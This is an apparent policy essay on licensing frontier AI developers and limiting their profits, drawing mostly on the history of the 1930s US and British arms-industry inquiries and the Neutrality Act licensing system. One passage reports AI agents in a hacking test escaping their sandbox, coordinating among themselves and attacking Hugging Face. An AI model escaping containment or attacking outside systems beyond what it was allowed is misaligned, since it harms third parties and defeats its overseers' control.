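# Licensing private developers of dual-use frontier AI and limiting their profits

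## The question and the terms it uses

Licensing and profit limitation are two ways for a government to control private companies whose products can serve as weapons. Governments tried both on arms makers between the world wars, and in 2026 American legislators and campaigners proposed both for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The question is whether a government may require such a company to hold a licence, limit its profits, or do both, because its products have harmful uses as well as ordinary ones. A government can license a company without limiting its profits, or tax its profits heavily without restricting what it builds, so an argument for one measure does not by itself justify the other.

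Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Since the frontier keeps moving, a law needs a fixed criterion for which companies it covers. A common choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, but that amount measures the size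 of the training run and only indirectly what the model can do.

### One capability, two uses

A technology is dual use if it has both civil uses and military or seriously harmful ones. Finding flaws in software is a clear case, because it can let an engineer repair a flaw or an intruder break in, depending on who finds it first. OpenAI wrote of its own products in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that better models can strengthen defences and also enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale".

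Knowledge of a software flaw can be used to fix it or to break in, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The company gave its model GPT-6 Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how often the model could turn them into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during the test Astra also found and used two flaws that were new to the software's maintainers, and that OpenAI began disclosing them.

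On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks across many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. OpenAI set the threshold, led the assessment and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so the designation is a developer's finding about its own product, though it came with delays to parts of the model's development and release.

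Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly, as it set out in *Safety overview* (2026), but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Safeguards that block harmful uses of a dual-use model tend to block some civil uses too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

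The second piece of evidence is an intrusion that took place in July 2026. OpenAI was running hacking tests on AI agents, programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps, when the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and about 700 taking part in the attack. OpenAI had commissioned their analysis and limited it to one week of July. The company took about a week to discover what had happened.

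OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and traced most of the activity to a research model it used only internally. A licensing rule that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered that model.

The US military is also already using AI. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI firms, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). That is a small fraction of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

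### Licence, registration, audit and liability

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it begins an activity, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Proposals differ on which activities should require one. Tom's Guide explained in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and could lose it. An opinion article in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams proposed requiring a licence before a frontier developer's shares can be sold to the public.

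Approval regulation is a stricter form of licensing in which the developer must show that a product meets a safety standard before proceeding, as a drug maker must before selling a new medicine. An ordinary licence may depend only on facts about the company, such as who owns it, how well it guards its premises, and whether it has broken the rules before.

De facto licensing is government power over releases that works like a licence, although no statute creates one. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe current American practice in roughly this way. They write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill to require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

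Registration requires much less. A company that must register tells the government that it carries on an activity, but does not need approval to continue. The government learns who is doing what, which it may need to know before it can license anyone, but it gains no power to stop the activity.

An audit is an examination of a company's practices by someone who reports the findings. It can be internal or external, voluntary or compulsory. An audit alone can't stop a company from doing anything, so a separate rule has to set the consequences of a bad report. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 relied largely on voluntary auditing, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has since given frontier developers until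 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Several proposals would assign the examination to an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety practices. Whether the developer also needs a licence is a separate choice.

Unlike licensing, liability requires no permission in advance, but the company must pay if its product causes harm. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. The article in Common Dreams makes the standard objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves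 describe. This objection is strongest for the largest harms. For smaller ones, a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand, and the same article proposes adding liability to the licence.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Withdrawing the developer's licence does not affect copies people already have, so any control has to come before publication.

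The other term is regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. A licence that only large companies can afford protects them from smaller rivals, whatever else it does. Critics already accuse the leading developers of seeking such protection, saying their calls for safety rules serve to sideline American companies that favour more open models, according to Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*.

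### Five ways to limit gain

"Limiting profits" can mean at least five different things, and they reach different money.

Profit limitation, the oldest method of curbing profits in arms policy, is a legal ceiling on the profit a firm may keep, usually set as a percentage of contract price or of cost. Suppose a company fills a government contract priced at $110 million at a cost of $95 million, for a profit of $15 million. A ceiling of 10 percent of price lets it keep $11 million. A ceiling of 10 percent of cost lets it keep $9.5 million, though this limit rises with its costs. Under renegotiation, the government reviews contract profits afterward and recovers what it judges excessive, without fixing a percentage in advance. In arms policy, both methods applied only to what a firm earned from government work, but a frontier AI developer also sells to businesses, programmers and households.

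An excess profits tax has a wider reach because it applies to profit from any customer. It is a high tax on profit above a set normal level. If the law treats an 8 percent return on capital as normal, a company with $50 billion of capital has a normal profit of $4 billion. If it earns $10 billion, an 80 percent tax on the remaining $6 billion takes $4.8 billion. A company that reports no profit pays nothing, however much its shares are worth. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax of this kind, called a windfall profits tax, among the options open to American policymakers.

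That gap is large in the case of AI. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised about $81 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and each of its seven co-founders held shares worth about $20 billion, according to *Public Warning* in Common Dreams. Those fortunes consist of share value and do not depend on the company having made a profit that year, so the campaigners quoted in the article asked for a wealth tax.

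A capped-profit company limits how much its investors can receive, usually to a multiple of their investment. With a cap of 20 times, someone who invests $1 million can receive at most $20 million, and anything beyond that goes to the purpose named in the company's founding documents. The cap does not limit the company's own earnings. It is easy to adopt because it requires no legislation, but this also means that the people who control the founding documents decide whether it stays in place.

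A windfall clause is likewise a company's voluntary commitment, made in advance, to give away a share of its profits above an extremely high level. The company may never earn that much, so the clause might never take effect. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the windfall profits tax, which is compulsory and applies to profits above a normal return.

Public ownership changes who receives a company's profit without limiting its size. A public stake means shares in a company held by government or by a public fund. It can range from a few percent to full nationalisation and, depending on the terms, may carry voting rights. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in stock to a new sovereign wealth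 fund. The fund would support dividend payments, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The categories of taxation and public ownership can overlap. The Sanders measure is formally a tax, but its effect is public ownership. Ramzanali counts taxing windfall profits and public ownership as separate options, while Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

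### Who raises the question now

Sanders has backed bills on both parts of the question, one for authorisation and one for public ownership. Senator Elizabeth Warren has told Congress that it has an obligation to regulate because technology executives cannot police themselves, the Associated Press reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared the pursuit of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette. The group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Many heads of AI companies have said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, but have not made clear how much oversight they would accept. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, 64 percent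 of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

### Where the question comes from

Governments first took up the question in a treaty, the Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect on 10 January 1920. The victors of the First World War founded the League to keep the peace. In Article 8, member states agreed that the private manufacture of arms, meaning production by companies rather than the state, was "open to grave objections". They directed the League's Council to advise how to prevent its "evil effects" (US State Department, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*).

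The League Covenant did not specify the "evil effects" of private arms manufacture. It required the Council to have due regard for members that could not make the weapons they needed for their own safety, since a ban on private makers would have left those members dependent on governments that owned arms factories. So the Covenant included an objection to private manufacture but no rule against it, and the Council could only advise. Members also agreed to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments and about industries that they could adapt to war. This was an early acknowledgement of dual use, and the duty resembled registration between states more than licensing. The United States stayed outside the League and accepted none of these obligations.

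The popular case against the arms makers came over a decade later. In 1932 the French journalist Xavier de Hauteclocque profiled the arms dealer Basil Zaharoff, and the profile gave English readers the phrase "merchant of death". Two books followed in 1934, *Merchants of Death* by H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen and *Iron, Blood and Profits* by George Seldes. Such writers accused the companies of spreading war scares, forming international cartels, manipulating newspapers and corrupting the officials who bought from them.

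H. H. Mulliner, a director of the British gun maker Coventry Ordnance Works, wanted more orders for his firm and circulated a story that Germany was about to overtake Britain in building warships. The story reached the press, Parliament paid for four more ships, and Germany raised its own spending in response. Mulliner's firm received only a small part of the work, and he later described his role in letters to *The Times*. A scare of this kind is weak evidence for the theory that arms makers cause wars in general. In 1934 the US Senate formed the Nye Committee to investigate the industry.

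## What the arms inquiries of 1934 to 1936 found

### How the Senate committee worked

Peace campaigners proposed a Senate inquiry. Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom helped persuade Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, to take it up, according to Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports*. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, had the narrower aim of taking the profit out of war. The Senate set up a seven-member special committee on 12 April 1934, and its Democratic majority made Nye chairman.

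The Senate's resolution described the commercial motive as a factor "often believed to stimulate and sustain wars" and told the committee to consider whether the government should have a monopoly on arms manufacture. Nye, who was less guarded, promised beforehand that the investigation would show war and preparation for war to be a matter of profit for the few, according to *Merchants of Death*, an account by the Senate's historians.

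The committee could compel companies to hand over their files, and much of its best evidence came from letters and minutes that executives had not expected outsiders to read. Between September 1934 and February 1936 it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont of the DuPont chemical company. The testimony and documents filled 39 volumes and covered the munitions industry, bidding for naval shipbuilding contracts, war profits, and the events that led to American entry into the First World War in 1917.

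The U.S. Senate's munitions committee had too few accountants to check peacetime profits contract by contract. It admitted in its *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) that this would have taken a very large staff several years, so most of its peacetime figures are the companies' own. The inquiry also caused trouble abroad. Time magazine wrote that the first hearings had insulted most of Latin America and ended in diplomatic confusion, and by February 1936 the committee was withholding the names of some agents and the country they worked in.

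### Selling arms abroad

All seven committee members agreed to the main findings of the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936). The report is dated 24 February, the Senate's legislative day, but the committee submitted it on 20 April.

Almost all of the companies made civilian goods as well as military ones, as frontier AI developers do. Westinghouse, General Electric, General Motors and du Pont sold mainly to civilian customers, while the aviation companies and the gun maker Colt sold most of their output to the armed services. The Army also made its own rifles, cartridges and field artillery, and the Navy made its own guns, most of its propellant powder and half of its battleships.

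The committee harshly criticised the companies' sales methods. It found that almost every company it investigated had at times used favours and commissions that were in effect bribes to foreign officials or their close friends. It acknowledged that these were the practices of agents in the field, that foreign competitors had set the standard, and that some company heads in America apparently did not know about them.

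The committee thought bribery endangered peace as well as honest government. If an agent bribes officials in one country to buy far more arms than before, neighbouring countries take fright and buy arms too. After the First World War, Chile bought a battle fleet from the British arms firm Vickers, which caused agitation in Argentina, Brazil and Peru. Vickers led sales to Chile and Argentina, and the American submarine builder Electric Boat led sales to Peru and Brazil. Electric Boat sold weapons to Peru even though its president recognised that the weapons Peru could afford would not bring it victory over a better-armed neighbour and would tend to bring a conflict closer. In China, a Boeing agent who had sold ten planes to the government in Canton reported that the deal was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking.

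Letters like these are good evidence of what the salesmen wanted, but weaker evidence of what governments did as a result. Salesmen had reason to exaggerate their own importance, and arms companies had not created the territorial dispute between Chile and Peru.

The committee found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, but it found many instances of companies opposing such proposals. When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, an Electric Boat vice president complained to Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the State Department. Before a 1925 international conference on the arms trade, the Commerce Department heard manufacturers' objections at a meeting that du Pont representatives attended. The American delegation then helped weaken the draft treaty in two important respects, according to State Department documents that the committee had seen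 but did not publish. The du Pont representatives concluded that the treaty would cause exporters only a few inconveniences.

The best-known case concerns the 1927 naval disarmament conference at Geneva. The three biggest American shipyards had just received cruiser orders worth $53.7 million, which a successful conference would have cut. They secretly employed a lobbyist named Shearer, who went to Geneva with confidential Navy information and later claimed credit for the conference's failure. His claim proves little because he was promoting himself, but there is firmer evidence of the payments, the secrecy and the yards' interest in the outcome.

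The government also influenced the arms companies, and part of what looked like corporate power over the state came from the state's own policy of keeping its suppliers in business. The War Department encouraged companies to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would survive until the next war, and it ranked this above keeping the designs secret. One general thought it vastly more important to keep du Pont making military propellants than to protect secrets about how it made them. The committee also saw signs that the Navy used the shipbuilders to lobby for its budget.

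### Shipyards and war profits

The committee spent 38 days on naval shipbuilding and heard 67 witnesses from nine companies. It concluded that, except perhaps for submarines, about $130 million of contracts in 1933 had been awarded without hard competition among yards that equally wanted the work. The evidence of collusion was circumstantial but strong. In 1929, when the Navy asked for bids on two cruisers, each of the three biggest yards bid on one and got one. In 1933 two shipbuilders wrote down lists of the low bidders weeks before the Navy opened the bids, and one of them admitted discussing which ships he wanted with his two main competitors. The committee suspected that the yards had discussed their bids, but did not claim to have proved an explicit agreement.

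The companies reported these profits on peacetime work for the Navy, which the committee listed without checking them:

| Contract | Company | Profit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour plate (best of three contracts) | Carnegie Steel | no dollar figure | 57.9% |
| Cruiser *Chester* | New York Shipbuilding | $2,946,706 | 36.9% |
| Cruiser *Houston* | Newport News | $2,800,945 | 35% |
| Cruiser *Indianapolis* | New York Shipbuilding | $3,007,049 | 33.4% |
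| Cruiser *Northampton* | Bethlehem | $2,200,000 | 25.4% |
| Aircraft carrier *Ranger* | Newport News | $3,050,000 | 23.1% |
| Cruiser *Portland* | Bethlehem | $2,058,796 | 21.8% |

Navy officials had been telling Congress that the profit on the *Chester* was $983,000, a third of what the builder reported to the committee. The Navy never examined the private yards' costs and had no staff to do so. Preliminary studies estimated that building a cruiser in the government's own navy yards cost about $2.1 million less than in private yards in 1927 and $1.8 million less in 1929. The shipbuilders admitted that they had raised prices in 1933 because the Navy wanted so many ships at once.

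The committee called the shipbuilders' record in the First World War "close to being disgraceful". Treasury audits of that period showed profits as high as 90 percent. Companies had added questionable charges to contracts that repaid their costs plus a margin, and had changed contract dates to avoid wartime taxes.

One court case shows how such profits came about. The government sued Bethlehem, alleging that the company had knowingly inflated its estimates for wartime contracts with the Emergency Fleet Corporation, the federal shipping agency. Bethlehem's profits on these contracts had averaged just over 22 percent of its costs. The special master who heard the case for the federal district court found no fraud. He reasoned that the government had knowingly accepted Bethlehem's price because it needed the company's organisation and could not force an unwilling company to perform. He also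 pointed out that shipbuilders made even more in peacetime, citing figures that the Senate committee had been the first to put on record.

The committee's own disclosures had therefore become an argument for the company. The committee concluded that only strict control of profits in peacetime could keep them down in war. Congress had already tried to limit profits in the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, but the committee judged that law unenforceable without a huge force of accountants.

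### Did the arms makers cause the war?

Much of the public believed that arms makers had drawn the United States into the war in 1917. The committee did not confirm this. It wrote that its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers and their agents", which left open the possibility that arms makers had contributed. It added that wars rarely have a single cause, and that leaving selfishly interested organisations free to frighten nations into military activity is against the peace of the world.

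Later official accounts make the same distinction. The Senate's historians write that committee members found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says there was ample evidence that the industry profited handsomely from the war but little support for the theory that it had conspired to bring the country into it. The American Conservative notes that even *Merchants of Death*, by Engelbrecht and Hanighen, explicitly denied that munitions makers were the sole cause of American participation.

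The profits alone could not show whether the builders had wanted the war, because a government that needs ships at once and cannot compel anyone to build them will pay a high price either way. The Bethlehem case can be explained this way, without assuming a plot.

The committee's wider claim survived. According to the encyclopedia entry that the Boston Public Library reproduces, the committee held that many people besides big businessmen had stood to gain from war and preparations for it, and that this had made it harder to keep the country out of war. If so, removing the arms makers' profits would have removed only part of the pressure to fight.

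Early in 1936 Nye suggested that President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat who had died in 1924, had withheld essential information from Congress while it considered declaring war. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, replied in a packed chamber and struck his desk until his knuckles bled. The Senate then cut off the committee's funding, which ended the inquiry.

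### The split over government ownership

All seven members thought the industry needed at least strict regulation. Nye and the Democrats Bennett Champ Clark, James Pope and Homer Bone went further and recommended government ownership. Vandenberg, Walter George (a Democrat) and Warren Barbour (a Republican) recommended strict control of private companies.

The majority proposed nationalising only part of the munitions industry, although Press Association's *Munition Makers*, a dispatch from Washington, described the plan as nationalisation of the industry. The government would own enough plant to build all the Navy's warships and make all gun forgings, projectiles and armour plate, and enough to make the powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns that the War Department needed. These plants would cover only peacetime needs. In a war, private factories would make the rest with tools and dies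 that the government had bought in advance.

The majority proposed leaving aircraft manufacture in private hands, although the makers depended almost entirely on government orders or indirect subsidies. It reasoned that aeroplane and engine design was still developing rapidly, whereas guns and armour plate were more standard articles. It proposed strict control of everything else left in private hands, covering profits and activities at home and abroad.

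The majority's main reason was that companies easily evade regulation, and it cited the shipbuilders' response to the 1934 profit limit. It added that effective control of a company's foreign dealings would mean controlling its management, which could not work while the company remained private. It also wanted to free the Army and Navy from pressure by suppliers seeking orders, help with foreign sales and support against embargoes.

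The committee believed the change was practical because the government already made so much. It estimated that expanding the navy yards to build all the ships for a considerable naval race would cost as little as $23.6 million, about eight times the profit that New York Shipbuilding reported on the *Chester*. It could compare bids directly on projectiles, where Frankford Arsenal, a government plant in Philadelphia, underbid every steel company on 35 of 71 items between 1926 and 1935. The count rose to 48 once the committee added the government's cost of inspecting private work. The committee acknowledged that bids are only a rough guide to costs, and noted that a plant with steady orders can produce more cheaply than one that gets them occasionally.

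The three dissenters accepted the other findings but expected government plants to create their own pressure for arms, because towns that depended on a plant would lobby to keep it at full capacity whatever the country needed. Running the plants below capacity to avoid this would raise the cost of each item, which would give the government another reason to produce more. The dissenters also feared that concentrating production in government hands would leave no private manufacturers ready for an emergency, so the country would have to keep its own plants going at an extravagant rate in peacetime. They would have nationalised only "in a few isolated instances".

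Neither side answered the other's strongest argument. The dissenters asked for "rigid and conclusive" control but did not explain how it would work better than earlier attempts, even though they had signed the finding that no effective profit limitation existed at the time. The majority saw no danger of overproduction because no service official had reported that government plants oversupplied the forces with weapons. This is weak evidence, since military officials have little reason to complain of having too many. Congress did not adopt the majority's plan.

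### The British Royal Commission

The American hearings had exposed the dealings of British firms, especially Vickers, and British newspapers covered them closely. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald announced a Royal Commission, an official inquiry by appointed members, on 18 February 1935. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, calls the campaign against private arms makers the interwar peace movement's greatest and credits it with bringing about the Commission. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, 90 percent of participants in the Peace Ballot, a mass canvass by the League of Nations Union, wanted an international agreement to prohibit the manufacture and sale of arms for private profit. Participation was voluntary, so the figure overstates agreement in the country as a whole.

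Sir John Eldon Bankes, a former appeal judge, chaired the Commission. The government asked it whether Britain should replace private arms manufacture with a state monopoly, either alone or together with other countries. It also asked whether anything could reduce the "evil effects" mentioned in the League Covenant, and whether export controls needed revision. The Commission held 22 public sessions but could not summon witnesses or put them under oath, so it relied heavily on scandals that the Americans had uncovered, as *The Arms Trade on Trial* (Arming All Sides, 2014) recounts. More than fifty organisations sent submissions in favour of abolishing private manufacture.

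Two former ministers of munitions argued for abolishing private arms manufacture. David Lloyd George, who had also been prime minister, said that rearmament doubles the value of holdings in an arms company and disarmament halves it, which gives investors a stake in rearmament. Christopher Addison called private manufacture inefficient. *Arms Inquiry*, a press report, quotes him as saying that until May 1915 only the state arsenal at Woolwich had delivered supplies as promised, and that private firms had fallen so far behind that the army narrowly escaped defeat. Addison had helped run the state's wartime munitions effort and was defending his own record, though Lloyd George shared that experience and reached the same conclusion.

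Sir William Jowitt, a lawyer who spoke for the Union of Democratic Control, pointed to a gap in the export rules that arose from dual use. Aircraft and the raw chemicals for explosives needed no export licence, so a company could ship a "commercial" aeroplane and have guns fitted abroad. Jowitt thought only a total ban on arms exports would close the gap.

The companies defended themselves badly. Vickers executives said the company made most of its profit in peacetime and that the government, its main customer, kept it under good control. Sir Charles Craven, its managing director, told the Commission that he had never been injured by a gun but had once nearly lost an eye to a Christmas cracker. Harry McGowan, chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, agreed that his company had sold chemicals to China and Japan during their conflict. He said he had no objection to selling to both sides and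 was "not a purist in these things". J. A. Spender, one of the commissioners, later wrote that he took the scandals more seriously after hearing the defence.

Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to the Cabinet and to the Committee of Imperial Defence, made the government's case. In May 1936 he told the Commission that private manufacture was "not so sinister, powerful, or inefficient" as some witnesses had said, according to United Press Association's *Arms Commission*. He was terrified of abolishing it because he expected disaster to follow. The timing helped his case, because German troops had entered the Rhineland in March, the government had published rearmament plans the same month, and private firms would have to supply much of what it bought. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician who had given evidence for abolition, later told the Commons that the year's munitions purchases came to about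 £80 million, mostly from private firms, according to Hansard's *Arms Private Manufacture*.

Hankey also argued that selling arms to a possible enemy was useful because Britain would then know what weapons it would face. His example was the Dardanelles campaign of 1915, in which Turkish troops fired British-made munitions at British soldiers.

### What the Commission said about a state monopoly

The Commission reported in October 1936. It unanimously recommended more state control, but did not recommend a state monopoly. Politicians and reporters summarised its reasoning differently.

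Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, told the Commons in November 1936 that the Commission thought a system of state monopoly "undesirable", according to Hansard (1936). This fairly described the Commission's view of a monopoly in Britain alone. Its view of an international monopoly was more conditional. It could not recommend that Britain promote one "while present conditions obtain", as British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance* summarised its view in May 1937. The government accepted both conclusions.

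The commissioners would have left arms manufacture private in peacetime but ended private profit from it when a war began. In July 1937 Noel-Baker asked whether the government would accept the Commission's recommendation to nationalise arms production in wartime and abolish all private profit from it, and Inskip replied, "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1937). United Press Association's *British Findings* relayed an advance account of the report in *The Times*, which likewise described a plan for the government to take full control of munitions making and conscript capital as soon as war broke out.

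They wanted a Ministry of Supply to oversee procurement in peacetime. Hankey opposed this as well, and the Cabinet gave him the report to handle. According to Arming All Sides, he did nothing with it for three months and then gave ministers a version that left out every recommendation contrary to existing policy. The government published a nearly identical text as its White Paper, the official statement of its decisions, in May 1937. It did not set up a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

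The Commission also worried that arms firms used patriotic societies to spread propaganda for larger armed forces. The aircraft maker Frederick Handley Page had once offered the Air League, a society that campaigned for British air power, £5,000 a year for two years on condition that it appointed a particular general as its secretary and gave him a free hand. He withdrew the offer after *The Times* published it.

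### Historians' verdicts and the Neutrality Acts

*The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s* (1997), by Matthew Coulter, presents the Nye Committee as an early critic of what people later called the military-industrial complex, the shared interests of armed services, government agencies, companies and lenders. Coulter rejects the usual view among historians of the Cold War period, who treated the committee as a naive isolationist hunt for wicked arms dealers. A historian who endorsed the book credits it with showing that the committee's work went well beyond Nye's own narrow views. The findings on the War Department and the Navy support Coulter's view over the older one, because they describe officials and suppliers who needed each other.

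The hearings were still theatrical, and Nye had announced his conclusion in advance. Arming All Sides, which relies largely on a 1994 article about the Royal Commission by the historian David Anderson, calls the September 1934 hearings a "show-trial investigation". Harry Truman, who led the Senate's inquiry into defence contracts during the Second World War, dismissed Nye's inquiry as demagoguery and thought it had left the country less prepared for that war.

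Assessments of the Royal Commission also differ. Anderson, in *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry*, writes that it rebuked the government for lax control of arms exports and recommended sweeping changes. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* says that it failed to propose any concrete action against the manufacturers. Both can be right if most of the proposals concerned how government was organised, as the proposal for a Ministry of Supply did. *Arming All Sides* considers the Commission probably the closest Britain has come to banning the private sale of arms. That gives too much credit to a body that advised against the ban, although support for abolition was broad.

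The largest disagreement is over whether the Senate committee inspired the Neutrality Acts, which Congress passed between 1935 and 1937 to stop arms sales and loans to countries at war. The first act also set up a system of arms export licences. The Senate's historians say the committee inspired three such acts. If they are right, the inquiry had serious consequences, because many historians now believe the acts helped Nazi Germany by denying arms to its opponents. Congress abandoned the policy in 1941.

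Congress was also under pressure from outside the committee. By the mid-1930s the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Federation of Labor, the Hearst newspapers and the main farmers' and teachers' organisations all accepted the case against the arms makers to some degree, according to The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death*. Fifty thousand veterans marched for peace in Washington in April 1935. The movement that had obtained the inquiry was also demanding neutrality, so Congress might have acted without any hearings. Publicity from the hearings may have moved votes on the first neutrality act, but the committee's main findings on the arms trade could not have, because Congress passed the act in 1935, after a year of headlines but months before those findings were issued.

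## How governments licensed arms makers and nuclear companies

### The Neutrality Act's licensing system

The first Neutrality Act combined a temporary arms embargo with a permanent licensing system. Section 2 of U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* (1935) created the National Munitions Control Board, made up of the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, the Navy and Commerce. The Board had to meet only once a year, and the State Department did the daily work. According to the State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry*, the Nye Committee had helped prepare the legislation, so it had some influence on the licensing rules, whether or not it affected the votes.

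Anyone in the business of making, exporting or importing arms had to register with the Secretary of State. A company gave its addresses, listed the weapons it dealt in and paid $500 for a certificate that lasted five years. Manufacturers had to register even if they never sold abroad. The President decided, on the Board's recommendation, which articles counted as arms. A registered company needed a licence to export or import any of them, and had to keep records for the Board to inspect. Violators faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Government departments could not buy arms from an unregistered company, which seriously threatened firms that depended on military orders.

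The fee was steep for a small workshop, but in 1937 Congress cut it to $100 for companies with annual arms sales below $50,000 and refunded the difference to those that had already paid more, according to the text in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938).

The system's main weakness was that the State Department could not refuse a license merely because it thought a sale unwise. The key sentence of the Act began "Licenses shall be issued", and it required the department to license any registered applicant unless the export would violate the Act itself, another American law or a treaty.

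The Spanish Civil War exposed this weakness. The embargo covered only wars between states, so it did not apply when fighting broke out in Spain in July 1936. The American government wanted to stay out and asked exporters not to apply for licences. Joseph Green, who ran the department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, would "either wheedle or scare the applicant into dropping his request", according to Time's *The Cabinet Vimalert Affair*. This worked for about five months. Then Robert Cuse, a dealer in second-hand aircraft from Jersey City, insisted on his right to a licence, and in December the department licensed him to ship aircraft and engines worth $2,777,000 to the Spanish government's side. In a telegram reprinted in *The United States and the Spanish Civil War*, it told American embassies that "the right to a license could not be denied". Early in January it had to license another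 exporter's shipment, worth $4.5 million.

President Roosevelt asked Congress for a new law on 6 January 1937. Congress passed it the same afternoon, and he signed it two days later. The law, which applied only to the Spanish Civil War, banned arms exports to Spain and cancelled the licences for arms that had not yet left.

The department could refuse a licence when another statute gave it grounds. After the Army and Navy objected to foreign sales of advanced aircraft developed with public money, Roosevelt ordered the department to refuse certain licences under the Espionage Act, as Time's *Army Navy Air Pressure* reported. Otherwise the department relied on persuasion, which registration made easier because officials knew whom to ask. Green (1938) wrote to 148 registered aircraft companies and individuals that the department would "with great regret" license exports to countries that bombed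 civilians, but a company that ignored the letter was still entitled to its licence.

### What the records made visible

The National Munitions Control Board had to report to Congress every year, list every registered company and give full information about the licences. Its first report ran to 82 pages and sold for 15 cents, according to a catalogue entry for the National Munitions Control Board (1937). The British government disclosed less. When a member of Parliament asked about arms exports in May 1937, a minister said the government had issued 169 licences in six months but would not disclose the goods or the destinations (Hansard, 1937).

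American officials could also use the licensing records to check suspicions about particular shipments. In March 1937 the State Department wanted to know whether American arms were reaching Spain through Mexico. It told its embassy in Paris that it had licensed no Wright Cyclone aircraft engines for Mexico between July 1936 and 5 March 1937, when it licensed six for a Mexican airline. The Mexican government had guaranteed that it would not re-export them. The department said it had no evidence of illegal engine exports.

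Licence records could not show smuggling, though. Time reported that most arms dealers agreed small illegal shipments were leaving the country. The Act required records only of imports, exports and manufacture for export, so the government could see little of what manufacturers produced for American customers.

It is hard to tell how well such laws worked elsewhere. The League of Nations' *National Control of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) compared arms controls in fourteen countries, but it covered only what the laws required because the League's secretariat found very little information about how they worked in practice.

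### The Arms Export Control Act and ITAR

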